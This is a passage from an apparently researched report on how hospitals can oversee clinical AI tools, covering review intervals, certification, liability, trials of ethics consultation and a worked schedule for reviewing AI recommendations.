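The guidance sets no interval in weeks or months. Other American organisations and individuals have been more specific. The American College of Healthcare Executives' *Healthcare Leaders and the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a regular ethics evaluation of each AI system, covering safety, patients' autonomy and their relationship with clinicians. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) will advocate regular audits of AI-driven clinical review tools. In April 2026 the physician Matthew Gold submitted a more ambitious proposal, *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, to the AMA's section for hospital medical staffs.

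| Source | Frequency | Who would review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | More often for tools that influence clinical decisions; no interval | Staff whom the hospital designates | Voluntary guidance |
| American College of Healthcare Executives | Regularly, "such as every three months" | Not stated; leaders should consider using an ethicist | Advice to executives |
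| AMA policy reported by TechTarget | Every year, and after significant changes | Not stated | Policy the AMA will advocate |
| Gold | Weekly, every two weeks or monthly | Physician-led meetings | Proposed resolution |

Gold's meetings would cover all patients whose care involved AI recommendations, which is unrealistic for a tool that produces many alerts. In the study of sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals, the average hospital had about 40 alerts a day before Covid-19, or 1,200 a month. Spending one minute on each would take 20 hours, and most hospitals have other tools too. A monthly meeting is feasible only if someone selects the cases first.

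The executives' three-month interval is easier to manage, and theirs is the only one of the four proposals to combine an ethics evaluation with a suggested interval. However, they give no evidence that three months is better than two or six.

### Playbooks and certification

When the guidance came out, CHAI (2025) said hospitals could interpret it flexibly, and announced that more practical playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that more than 100 healthcare organisations contributed to the playbooks, which cover eight subjects, including policy, staffing and resources, risk and impact assessments, and the management of outside suppliers. None of the headings mentions ethics, though an impact assessment could include it.

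The Joint Commission launched the certification days later, and it was under way by 12 June 2026, when the law firm Hooper Lundy published its notice *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care*. The standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and a combined area of transparency, education and training. Organisations can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

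The certificate applies to the organisation, not its products, so a certified hospital may still use a poor AI product. In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first network to earn the certificate. The network tells patients that they can ask their care team how AI may support their care, which helps only those who suspect that AI is involved.

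No study appears to have compared patient outcomes at certified and uncertified hospitals. A simple comparison would be misleading, because the first hospitals to apply probably already had better oversight.

### The burden on small hospitals

Palmieri and colleagues think the guidance could improve safety, but they object that it leaves each hospital to carry it out alone. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. These hospitals are more likely to buy a ready-made tool and trust the vendor's assurances, and they may lack the money and expertise to run their own bias audits. Palmieri and colleagues say continuous monitoring may be one of the most expensive requirements.

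Many hospitals weren't doing these checks before the guidance. In a survey by Nong and co-authors, published in *Health Affairs* in 2025 and cited by Palmieri and colleagues, 61% of hospitals that used AI had tested its accuracy on local data and 44% had used their own data to test for bias. The survey answers are also weak evidence that the tests were good, since a badly designed test could have missed the main fault in the Epic sepsis model.

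In the Harvard Gazette interview *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Glenn Cohen said people at large hospital systems had told him that vetting a complex new algorithm and how a hospital uses it can cost $300,000 to $500,000. At that price, vetting the three to five tools that Stanford hoped to introduce each year would cost $0.9 million to $2.5 million a year. Cohen fears that patients outside the big academic centres will go without useful AI, even though hospitals with few specialists might gain the most from it.

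His cost figure is second-hand and concerns complex tools, so it doesn't apply to every review. The guidance also lets hospitals share the work with vendors and use existing staff. Even a small hospital could spare the staff hours to review 50 sepsis cases, as in the earlier example, but not to properly compare groups of patients.

Palmieri and colleagues would prefer a system in which somebody does much of the evaluation once, for everyone. They compare this to medical licences, since hospitals rely on state agencies to establish that a doctor is competent. Their article discusses two ways to get there:

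- Private assurance laboratories could vet algorithms on behalf of many hospitals. CHAI proposed such a network and the Biden administration was sympathetic, but the Trump administration opposes it. The worry is that a coalition with many industry members could favour the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator.
- The FDA could review more AI tools. It currently concentrates on automated tools that work without a physician's involvement, and would need a much larger budget to cover the rest.

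Central testing would save much repeated work, but it can't replace local checks. Cohen himself says the same tool may give very different results in different hospitals, depending on their staff, training and resources, and the Epic model's wide range of results supports him. A laboratory also can't find out whether the nurses on one ward ignore an alert, or whether a doctor uses a mortality score in a way her patient would object to. A sensible division would leave technical testing to a shared laboratory and these questions to the hospital.

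### Legal force in the United States and Europe

The guidance is voluntary, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission hadn't made it part of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. It may still matter in court, because guidance from a respected organisation can influence whether judges find that a hospital took reasonable care. A doctor being sued could use it to argue that testing the tool was the hospital's job. A small hospital might reply that it couldn't afford the tests, and Palmieri and colleagues think courts may take that into account.

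State law can go further. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) write in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that California's new laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for AI in clinical care.

Under Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system will have legal duties as its "deployer", which the consultancy Cognizant summarises in *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. It must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months and immediately inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital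 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

None of these duties involves an ethics committee, but the duty to keep logs for at least six months would affect its work. A committee that reviewed a sample every three months would find the logs intact, but one that met once a year could find half of them already deleted. A committee investigating a cancer that a program missed a year earlier could also find that the logs from that case were gone. A hospital that plans such reviews should keep its logs for longer than six months.

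### The AMA's liability framework

The AMA published a framework in October 2026 on who should be liable when clinical AI harms a patient. The framework, which isn't law, divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who pays for a claim (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

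Two other AMA documents help explain the reasoning. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes a governance framework from earlier that month for AI agents that perform clinical functions. The framework bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under an older policy, which Gold reproduces, whoever requires the use of an AI system should bear the liability if that requirement prevents others from reducing the risk.

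In the Vanderbilt suicide-risk case, these principles would give the hospital much of the responsibility for the rule that turned a high score into a recommended hold, because its working group wrote that rule. The developer would be responsible for the accuracy of the score, and the physician for her assessment of the patient, since hospital policy let her override the recommendation.

In November the AMA went further. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that it will seek laws to protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. Such a law could relieve the fear that made the Vanderbilt physician consider a hold she thought was wrong. But a law written too broadly could also protect a doctor who carelessly dismissed a correct warning.

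### Whether hospitals should document their reviews

If a hospital is responsible for how it chooses and deploys AI, it has good reason to keep records of its reviews, because they can show that it tested the tool, looked for harm and acted on what it found. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, recommends logging each override with a brief reason, the tool's version and a time-stamped record of its output, so that a court or an internal review can reconstruct what happened.

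But records can also hurt a hospital. Suppose an ethics committee notes in March that a mortality score steers disabled patients towards comfort care, and the hospital is still using it the same way in September. The minutes would show that the hospital knew about the danger and had time to prevent it. Some hospitals may therefore prefer not to review their AI tools. That is a poor defence when the country's main accreditor has advised them to monitor those tools, and it leaves patients exposed to a fault that a review could have found.

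The committee should record which recommendations it examined, what it found, who must act and by what date, and when the correction was completed. Legal advisers can decide which parts of the discussion qualify for the confidentiality that protects patient safety reviews. If the hospital decides not to make a change, it should record the reason and the name of the person who decided.

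## Trials of clinical ethics consultation

No published study appears to have compared patients with and without ethics committee review of AI recommendations, so the closest randomised evidence comes from trials of ordinary ethics consultation. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* (Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, found four trials, none involving AI. All four compared consultation with usual care in intensive care units.

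| | One US hospital, 2000 | Seven US hospitals, 2003 | San Francisco, 2013 | Taiwan, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 70 | 551 | 384 | 62 |
| What led to consultation | A nurse identified a value conflict | A nurse identified a value conflict | Five days in intensive care | A doctor or nurse asked for help |
| Deaths in hospital, consultation v usual care | 60% v 60% | 63% v 58% | 32% v 25% | 79% v 72% |
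| Patients whose stays were compared | Those who died | Those who died | Those who died | All |
| Intensive care stay with consultation | 9 days shorter | 1.4 days shorter | No difference | 13 days shorter |
| Hospital stay with consultation | Not reported | 3 days shorter | No significant difference | 45 days shorter |

### Consultation in a value conflict

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the largest trial in *JAMA* in 2003. Nurses looked for adults whose care involved an existing or imminent conflict over values. According to Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, a case could qualify if members of the clinical team disagreed about whether to continue aggressive treatment, relatives disagreed about who should decide, or a clinician thought the care a family wanted was futile.

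The researchers assigned 278 patients to be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to receive usual care. If the treating doctor agreed, an ethics consultant worked through the same four topics as in the suicide-risk case. The consultant then helped the parties carry out any agreement or find a way to settle remaining disagreements, according to *Ethics consultations can help resolve conflicts*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the trial.

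Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent an average of 8.7 days there, compared with 11.6 days in the usual-care group. They also spent fewer days in intensive care (6.4 against 7.9) and on a ventilator (6.5 against 8.2). The difference in days of artificial feeding and fluids could have been due to chance.

Comparing only the patients who died is risky, because consultation can affect who dies in hospital. If it leads a family to stop ventilation for someone who would otherwise have survived to discharge, that person enters the comparison with a short stay. But this probably doesn't explain the whole result. At the usual-care death rate, about 159 patients in the consultation group would have died, and 173 did. Even if the 14 extra patients had all died on the day they joined the trial, the average stay would have fallen by only about 0.9 days, assuming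 the other 159 would have died anyway.

Many patients also didn't get the care they were assigned. About a quarter of the consultation group had no consultation, while 28% of the usual-care group had one. This mixing usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

The researchers took the similar death rates as evidence that consultation isn't a pretext for "pulling the plug". The critical care physician Uday Nanavaty, who reviewed the trial for Relias Media, was less sure. His doubt was justified, because the difference of 5 percentage points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 3 points fewer deaths to 13 points more.

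In Schneiderman's smaller trial, published in 2000, one of four ethics committee members consulted on each case. Among patients who died, those in the consultation group spent nine fewer days in intensive care. Each group had only 21 deaths, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 days.

### Consultation on the fifth day

*Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) tested whether an ethicist could do more good by getting involved before a conflict arose. From 2007 to 2010, the trial randomised 384 patients at California Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco who had been in intensive care for at least five days. An ethicist visited each patient in the intervention group, assessed the patient's condition, values and capacity to decide, looked for open or hidden conflicts, and followed the case until discharge.

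The intervention made no measurable difference. Patients who died had spent 23 days in hospital in the intervention group and 21 in the control group, with 11 days in intensive care in both. Time on a ventilator, days of artificial feeding and costs were also similar. In the intervention group, 75% of patients and the people who made decisions for them rated the care highly, compared with 84% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

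Schneiderman was a co-author, as was Albert Jonsen, who helped devise the four-topics approach. Given their backgrounds, both had good reason to hope for a better result, so they are unlikely to have designed the trial to fail.

### Consultation on request in Taiwan

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, studied 62 patients in three surgical intensive care units at National Taiwan University Hospital. In every case, a doctor or nurse had asked for an ethics consultation, most often because the clinical team and the family disagreed. The researchers then assigned 33 patients to consultation and 29 to usual care, which could include family meetings and help from a social worker.

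The staff reported a consensus about the goal of care for 28 of the 33 patients in the consultation group (85%) and 7 of the 29 in the usual-care group (24%). The difference is large, but the researchers defined consensus differently for each group. In the usual-care group, the patient or family and the clinicians had to agree, while in the consultation group somebody only had to follow one of the options the consultant had called acceptable. A case in which the family gave in without agreeing could therefore count as a consensus only in the consultation group.

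The difference in hospital stay is also less impressive than it looks, because most of it seems to have arisen before the conflict began, when consultation couldn't have caused it. The median stay was 25 days with consultation and 70 without, a gap of 45 days, but counted from the start of the conflict the medians were 7 and 21 days, a gap of 14. Medians don't subtract exactly, so this comparison is approximate. The 14-day gap is better evidence of an effect, although patients who had already been in hospital for much longer may have had conflicts that were harder to resolve. About three-quarters of the patients died, so a shorter stay often meant an earlier death.

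### Whether the trigger explains the results

Stays were shorter in the three trials where somebody had already identified a conflict, but not in the trial where consultation was scheduled for day five whether or not there was a conflict. Schildmann and colleagues suggest that this may explain the different results. An ethicist who sees everyone on day five will mostly meet patients whose families and doctors have no conflict to resolve, and many of these patients will recover. In the day-five trial, in San Francisco, 28% of the patients died, compared with 60% in the 2003 trial.

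If a quarter of long-stay patients had a value conflict, and consultation shortened their stays by three days but had no effect on other patients' stays, the average reduction across all long-stay patients would be only 0.75 days.

The San Francisco trial was too small to detect such a reduction, with 108 deaths against 329 in the 2003 trial. If stays varied as much in both trials, its margin of error was about five days in either direction, so it could easily have missed even a three-day reduction. The two results are therefore compatible with each other and with the trigger making no difference. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by randomising similar patients to consultation at day five or consultation when a conflict appears.

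The trigger is still the most plausible explanation for the pattern, and it also points to a compromise. Butler, who has run a trial of support for families in intensive care, told Kusterbeck that ethicists can't see every critically ill patient, and that it may be worth screening for early signs of conflict instead. Someone would then check patients for these signs on a schedule, and the ethicist would see those who show them.

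### What Cochrane concluded, and studies since

Schildmann and colleagues had several reasons to rate the certainty of all this evidence as very low, the lowest of four levels, which means that the true effects could be quite different from the estimates. Only one trial explained how it generated the random sequence. Two included fewer patients than planned and didn't report some of the outcomes they measured. The four trials used 41 outcome measures in total. If consultation had no effect, about two of these would still reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance.

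When the reviewers pooled deaths from all four trials, the risk was 10% higher with consultation (95% confidence interval 1% lower to 23% higher). Of every 100 patients, 46 died with usual care, and about 51 would die with consultation (between 45 and 57). This isn't good evidence that consultation causes deaths, and some of any increase could be among patients who wanted treatment to end and had it stopped. Those deaths can't be separated from unwanted ones because the trials didn't assess what the patients had wanted.

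The search for the Cochrane review ended in September 2018, and no comparable trial with patient outcomes appears to have been published since. Two newer studies examine mandatory consultation, which hospital policy requires in particular circumstances. *Impacts of mandatory clinical ethics consultation on resource utilization and ethical conflicts* (2025) compares medical with surgical intensive care units. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (2026) compares patients with and without neurological conditions. Neither comparison can show what would have happened without a consultation.

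*The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a January 2026 meta-analysis, includes the 2003 and San Francisco trials but classes both as palliative care consultations, so it adds no new evidence about ethicists. *The effect of proactive clinical ethics consultations on end of life care*, Veeva's copy of a trial registration, describes a randomised comparison of proactive consultation with routine care among 224 participants. That trial may eventually add evidence, but its results don't appear to be available.

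### Regular meetings for staff

Scheduled ethics rounds and moral case deliberation resemble a committee's regular review more than bedside consultation does. In moral case deliberation, a trained facilitator helps a group of staff reason through a concrete moral question from their own work but doesn't supply the answer. *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel*, a literature review, explains that the staff keep the right to decide what to do.

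The best recent evidence on regular ethics meetings comes from Sweden. *Effects of ethics communication in health care* (Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund, 2025) randomised nine wards at a university hospital. On five, groups of three to twelve staff met for an hour a month for six months. They described a difficult case, reflected on the emotions involved, stated the conflict of values, examined it from several perspectives and considered what they could do. The other four wards had no meetings.

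The researchers measured moral distress, the frustration or guilt that staff feel when something stops them from giving the care they think is right. After six months the two groups had almost the same average score, 67 and 66 on a scale from 0 to 432. Both had started low, which left little room for improvement. But staff on the wards with meetings gave a better rating to the ethical climate, meaning how openly and respectfully colleagues deal with ethical questions. Their average was 44 out of 60, compared with 37 on the other wards.

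This is weak evidence even for the climate. Only 58 people completed all three surveys, fewer than the 70 the researchers had calculated they needed. The analysis also appears to treat those 58 as independent, although colleagues on one ward share its climate, so the result is less certain than the statistics suggest. Nobody measured what happened to patients. The facilitators could have met every month for feedback but chose to meet only twice because their wards were short of staff.

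An earlier Swedish team compared psychiatry staff with and without ethics rounds. Their 2015 paper, listed in another literature review, *Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings*, states in its title that the rounds "do not improve the handling of ethical issues". A year later the team published interviews with participants under the title "Ethics rounds: An appreciated form of ethics support". Staff can evidently value ethics rounds that have no measurable effect on how they handle ethical problems.

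Meetings about a particular patient may do more for the staff who attend. Callahan, Behringer and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing neonatal intensive care unit clinicians’ distress via interprofessional meetings*, collected 416 pairs of surveys before and after short meetings that staff called when they needed them. Afterwards, participants were less distressed and more likely to feel that others had heard their view. The study had no control group, and people often feel calmer after an hour even without a meeting. *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals*, a scoping review from September 2026, lists many other nonrandomized studies.

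Researchers have also developed a questionnaire, the Euro-MCD, to record which outcomes of moral case deliberation participants consider important. *Outcomes of Moral Case Deliberation*, which describes its development, mentions that some participants complained that the sessions produced too much reflection and too little action. A committee that reviews AI recommendations should take that complaint seriously.

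### Is a shorter stay the right goal?

The American trials counted life-sustaining treatment as "nonbeneficial" if the patient later died in hospital. This outcome is easy to measure because hospitals record dates of admission and death, but the label depends on hindsight. Treatment that gave someone a fair chance of survival was reasonable even if it failed. Schildmann and colleagues add that some of the treatment counted as nonbeneficial may have been what the patient wanted.

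This measure can be badly misleading, as the case of the woman on a home ventilator shows. Suppose an ethicist makes sure that she gets the intensive care she asked for, and she dies after five weeks of it. By the trials' definition, the ethicist would have caused five weeks of nonbeneficial treatment. If the ethicist had instead persuaded her to accept comfort care against her wishes, the result would have looked much better.

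Families may also need time. Nanavaty recalls the mother of a dying young woman saying, "We know she is dying. What is the hurry to withdraw care?"

Trials can reasonably record length of stay and costs because, as defenders of these outcomes argue, hospitals and society need to know how an ethics service affects resources. But this need does not justify making them the main outcomes, since patients would have good reason to distrust an ethics service that aimed to save money.

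The alternatives also have problems. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to judge consultation by four outcomes: satisfaction, education, resolution of conflict, and "ethicality", or whether the decision was ethically right. They point out that a doctor may be satisfied merely because the consultant agreed with him, and that nobody had published a way to measure ethicality. They prefer consensus because it is one of consultation's stated aims, but everyone can agree on a bad decision, especially when the patient is unconscious. Satisfaction is also an incomplete measure. In Schneiderman's 2003 trial, 87% of those interviewed found the consultation helpful, but 29% of patients and relatives also found it stressful.

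Another possible measure is how often consultation changes treatment. *Clinical ethics consultations* summarises a study in which consultation changed patients' management in at least half of the cases about an adult's competence to refuse treatment or about decisions for an adult who lacked competence. This shows that doctors acted on the consultations, but not whether the changes were better for patients.

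Schildmann and colleagues suggest that future trials combine the care patients received near the end of life with their documented wishes. This is the best of these proposals because giving people the treatment they would choose is close to the purpose of ethics advice. It is also difficult because many patients have never written down what they want. Researchers would have to interview patients or relatives, and relatives sometimes misjudge what the patient wants.

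### What could carry over to AI review

The trials offer some evidence that an ethicist can change a patient's care within days. A disagreement between a family and a doctor about an AI mortality score is much like the conflicts in the 2003 trial, and consultation might help to settle it in the same way. The benefit may come largely from getting people to talk. *Ethics consults the talking cure*, a commentary on an older study, describes the consultants as helping staff to communicate and clarifying the issues, not as experts who told everyone what was right.

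What triggers a consultation likely matters, and this could also be true of reviews of AI recommendations. The ethicist in San Francisco probably spent most of their time on patients whose care nobody disputed, which is another reason for a committee to choose some AI recommendations deliberately instead of relying on a random sample.

The size of the effects in these trials can't be used to predict the effects of reviewing AI recommendations. For example, a reduction of three hospital days among patients who died doesn't indicate how many wrong antibiotic doses a committee would catch. Individual consultants did the work in San Francisco and Taiwan, and either a consultant or a small team did it in the 2003 trial, so none of the trials tested a committee meeting. All of them advised on care that was still under way, whereas a committee that samples last month's AI recommendations can usually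 help only future patients.

The largest gap is that none of the four trials measured whether ethicists can find an unnoticed error by comparing an AI output with the patient's record. Every consultation in the 2000, 2003 and Taiwanese trials began with a visible conflict. The evidence that local testing can find faults in an AI tool, as with the Epic sepsis model, comes from statistical work rather than ethics review.

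### A trial that would test it directly

A feasible trial could involve 12 hospitals that use the same kind of AI tool, such as a mortality score that prompts suggestions about treatment. The researchers should randomise hospitals rather than patients or wards. If a committee gets the tool's threshold changed, the change usually affects the whole hospital, so its other wards couldn't serve as a comparison. For a similar reason, *Enhancing palliative care in intensive care units*, the protocol for a trial of remote palliative care consultations, treats all participating units that share staff within one institution as a single group.

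All 12 hospitals would begin with their usual arrangements, an AI governance committee and ethics consultation on request. After three months, three hospitals chosen at random would add monthly ethics review of a sample of recommendations. Three more would join every three months, until all 12 had the review for the last three months of a 15-month trial. This stepped-wedge design gives every hospital the review eventually, which should make recruitment easier. It also lets researchers separate the effect of the review from changes that affect all the hospitals at once, such as a bad flu season. Each hospital would have to log its software updates, because an update at one site in the month its reviews began could produce a misleading result.

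The main outcome would be the share of AI recommendations followed by inappropriate care, meaning treatment that was clinically wrong or went against the patient's known wishes. It should count both wrong recommendations that doctors followed and right ones they overrode, since a review could make staff too suspicious of a good tool. Outside clinicians who don't know when each hospital started its reviews would read 100 randomly chosen cases per hospital each quarter, so that the committees don't measure their own success. They would judge each recommendation from the record up to that point, before learning what happened to the patient. Interviews with some patients and relatives would help establish what the patients had wanted.

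That makes 6,000 cases, which would take 1,000 hours to read once at ten minutes each. If 6% of recommendations led to inappropriate care at the start (an invented figure, which a pilot study should replace), the trial would have a nearly 90% chance of detecting a fall to 3%, under simple assumptions about how hospitals differ. It would probably miss a fall to 5%. Halving the rate is a lot to expect of a monthly meeting, and a hospital network would need many more sites to detect smaller benefits.

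Deaths and length of stay should be secondary outcomes, to check for harm. *Nudging Clinicians to Promote Serious Illness Communication for Critically Ill Patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a stepped-wedge trial of electronic prompts for intensive care staff, avoided the main weakness of the American ethics trials. The trial kept every patient in the analysis of length of stay and ranked deaths with the longest stays, so the prompts couldn't look successful just because patients died sooner. Length of stay and deaths didn't change, but one version of the prompt led to comfort-care orders about a day earlier, an effect the trial would have missed if it had measured only stays and deaths.

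Outside reviewers will sometimes find a patient who is still in danger, such as someone with a standing prescription for daily methotrexate. The reviewers would have to tell the hospital at once, even if it hadn't started its own reviews. This would make the comparison group slightly safer and the committees' benefit slightly harder to detect, but no research ethics committee should approve a trial that let reviewers withhold such a warning.

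A positive result would not show whether the ethicist made a difference, because any group that read 20 records a month might have achieved the same. A larger trial could test this by assigning some hospitals to review by a patient safety team with no ethicist or patient member. The two kinds of review might catch similar numbers of clinical errors, so the comparison should focus on care that went against patients' wishes, where an ethicist has the most to add.

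## A worked review schedule for one hospital

Suppose a 400-bed hospital wants to start regular ethics review of its AI recommendations without waiting for a trial. The hospital and its figures are invented to show how the parts of a review schedule could be combined. No study has tested how well this schedule would work.

The hospital uses three tools. A deterioration alert goes off about 40 times a day, the average for sepsis alerts before Covid-19 in the study of 24 hospitals. A mortality score flags about 80 patients a month and prompts their doctors to ask them what care they would want. A language model proposes treatments about 1,200 times a month, and clinicians override 120 of those proposals.

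Seven people sit on the review panel. The clinical ethics committee supplies the chair (a doctor), an ethicist and a patient member, and the AI governance committee supplies a data analyst. A second doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist come from the wards. The governance committee has authorised the panel to restrict or suspend any tool. Disputes about one patient's care still go to ethics consultation, and the patient safety committee still runs the conferences on AI failures.

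### How often to review each tool

Published proposals range from weekly to quarterly review. Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, suggests a governance committee could ask for a quarterly report on a deterioration tool's accuracy and any adverse events or near misses, while software checks performance daily or weekly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes weekly or monthly reviews by senior clinicians and safety teams, with extra reviews after incidents, sudden changes in performance or software updates. *AI Application Operations* (2026), which isn't specific to hospitals, combines weekly reviews of safety signals with monthly reviews of results and quarterly decisions about priorities.

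No study appears to have compared one review interval with another. But a hospital can partly reconcile the proposals by having software count alerts every week and people read records less often.

How often people should read records depends partly on how much harm can build up between reviews. Suppose a new fault in the language model causes 12 wrong proposals a month. If the fault starts at a random time and the next review always finds it, it causes an average of six wrong proposals under monthly review and 18 under quarterly. Real reviews miss many faults, so the true numbers would be higher.

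| Tool | Automatic check | Scheduled review by the panel | Events that trigger a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Weekly: override rate, and a search for known hazards such as daily methotrexate | Monthly | A new version or new instructions; three similar overrides in a week; a serious harm or near miss |
| Deterioration alert | Weekly: share of patients with an alert | Every three months | The share rises to one and a half times its usual level or falls by half; new monitors or laboratory tests; a death after a missed alert |
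| Mortality score | Monthly: number and mix of patients flagged | Use every three months, accuracy every year | A change in what the score prompts; a complaint from a patient or family; treatment limited against a patient's wishes |

The language model has the shortest review interval because its vendor can change it at any time and a bad proposal can reach a patient within hours. A pharmacist can also recognise many of its errors straight away. The deterioration alert can have a three-month interval because nobody could usefully read all 3,600 alerts from a quarter, and the weekly count should reveal a sudden change sooner. Three months also includes enough unplanned transfers to intensive care for the panel to see how many the alert missed.

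Nobody can know whether the mortality score's one-year prediction was right until a year has passed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that the outcomes needed to check medical AI often arrive late or can't be obtained at all. But if a doctor withholds intensive care from someone who wanted it, the panel may see this in the record within days. The panel therefore reviews how staff use the score much more often than it checks the predictions.

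The hospital should settle all this before a tool goes live. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that, before deployment, the oversight body approve the review interval, a named owner and a route for reporting incidents. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found similar advice across the literature but cautions that it isn't a validated checklist.

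Many hospitals would start with very little monitoring in place. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Regulators may eventually demand more. According to Agência Brasil's *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026), the head of the UK medicines regulator said in October that AI medical devices will need constant monitoring after approval instead of a single check beforehand.

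### When a model changes

A panel can't reread hundreds of records every time a developer updates a model, so it needs a way to decide which updates to review. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. The researchers, most of them at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, designed the framework for manufacturers that retrain their models. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that npj Digital Medicine published the study on 13 October 2026, and that AEGIS supports decisions but has no authority to approve anything.

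In the version released in March, the developer tests each new model on a fixed set of patient records that it never uses for training. AEGIS then applies these rules in order:

1. **Reject** the model if it performs below a safety floor.
2. Send it for **clinical review** if it is only just above the floor, or clearly worse than the first approved model.
3. Give **conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if the incoming data have shifted moderately or the model does poorly on measures such as fairness.
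4. **Approve** it otherwise.

A separate alarm goes off if the model already in use performs badly on the newest data, or if the data have changed drastically. The worst result is when the new model is rejected and the alarm goes off for the old one, because the hospital then has no safe version to use.

Afdideh and colleagues tried the rules on 11 successive versions of a sepsis model. They set the floor at 65% of sepsis cases caught, and the first version caught 72.3%. AEGIS approved eight versions, conditionally approved one, sent one for clinical review and rejected one. The version sent for review caught 70.2%, which was well above the floor but 2.1 points below the first version, and the rules permit a drop of only 1.5 points. The comparison with the first version is the most useful part of AEGIS for a hospital, because a tool that loses half a point with every update could pass each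 comparison with its predecessor and still become much worse.

The rules also need checking. The next version caught only 69.7% of cases, so by the same rule it should also have gone for clinical review, but the simulation approved it. The sepsis settings also have a gap. Conditional approval applies when between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, and the alarm applies when more than 90% have, so a shift in 80% of them would trigger neither by itself. Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative. They created the most extreme changes artificially, and they didn't test the framework's effect on patients or measure how much staff time it needs.

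The hospital can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can test the model on its own fixed set of cases. For the language model, the hospital could write 200 cases with known answers, including the methotrexate refill, and run them after every update. For the deterioration alert, it could use stored records of 200 patients who became critically ill.

A test of this size can't reliably show whether a version that scores close to the floor meets it. If a new version of the alert catches 140 of the 200 patients, or 70%, the true share could be anywhere from about 63% to 76%, so it might be below a floor of 65%. Afdideh and colleagues recommend taking this uncertainty into account when a test has fewer than about 500 records. The hospital could accept a version if the whole range is above the floor, refuse it if the whole range is below, and send it to the panel if the range includes the floor.

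The panel should also review any proposal to change what staff do with an output, such as linking the mortality score to a suggestion of comfort care, even if the model stays the same.

### How many records to read

If a share *p* of a tool's recommendations are wrong, the chance that one random record contains no error is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* random records all contain no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one contains an error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

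| Records read | Error rate among such records | Share of errors that reviewers recognise | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 random | 1% | All | 26% |
| 120 random | 1% | All | 70% |
| 299 random | 1% | All | 95% |
| 30 random | 1% | 70% | 19% |
| 30 overridden | 5% | All | 79% |

Each month, the panel reads 10 random proposals from the language model and 10 that clinicians overrode. That makes 30 of each per quarter and 120 per year. At this pace, reading 299 random proposals would take two and a half years.

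Reviewing overridden proposals turns up more errors per case because clinicians have already picked out some of the wrong ones. If 1% of the 1,200 monthly proposals are wrong, there are 12 errors. If 5% of the 120 overridden proposals are wrong, six of those errors are among them, and the other six are among the 1,080 proposals that clinicians followed. An overridden proposal is then nine times as likely to be wrong as a followed one.

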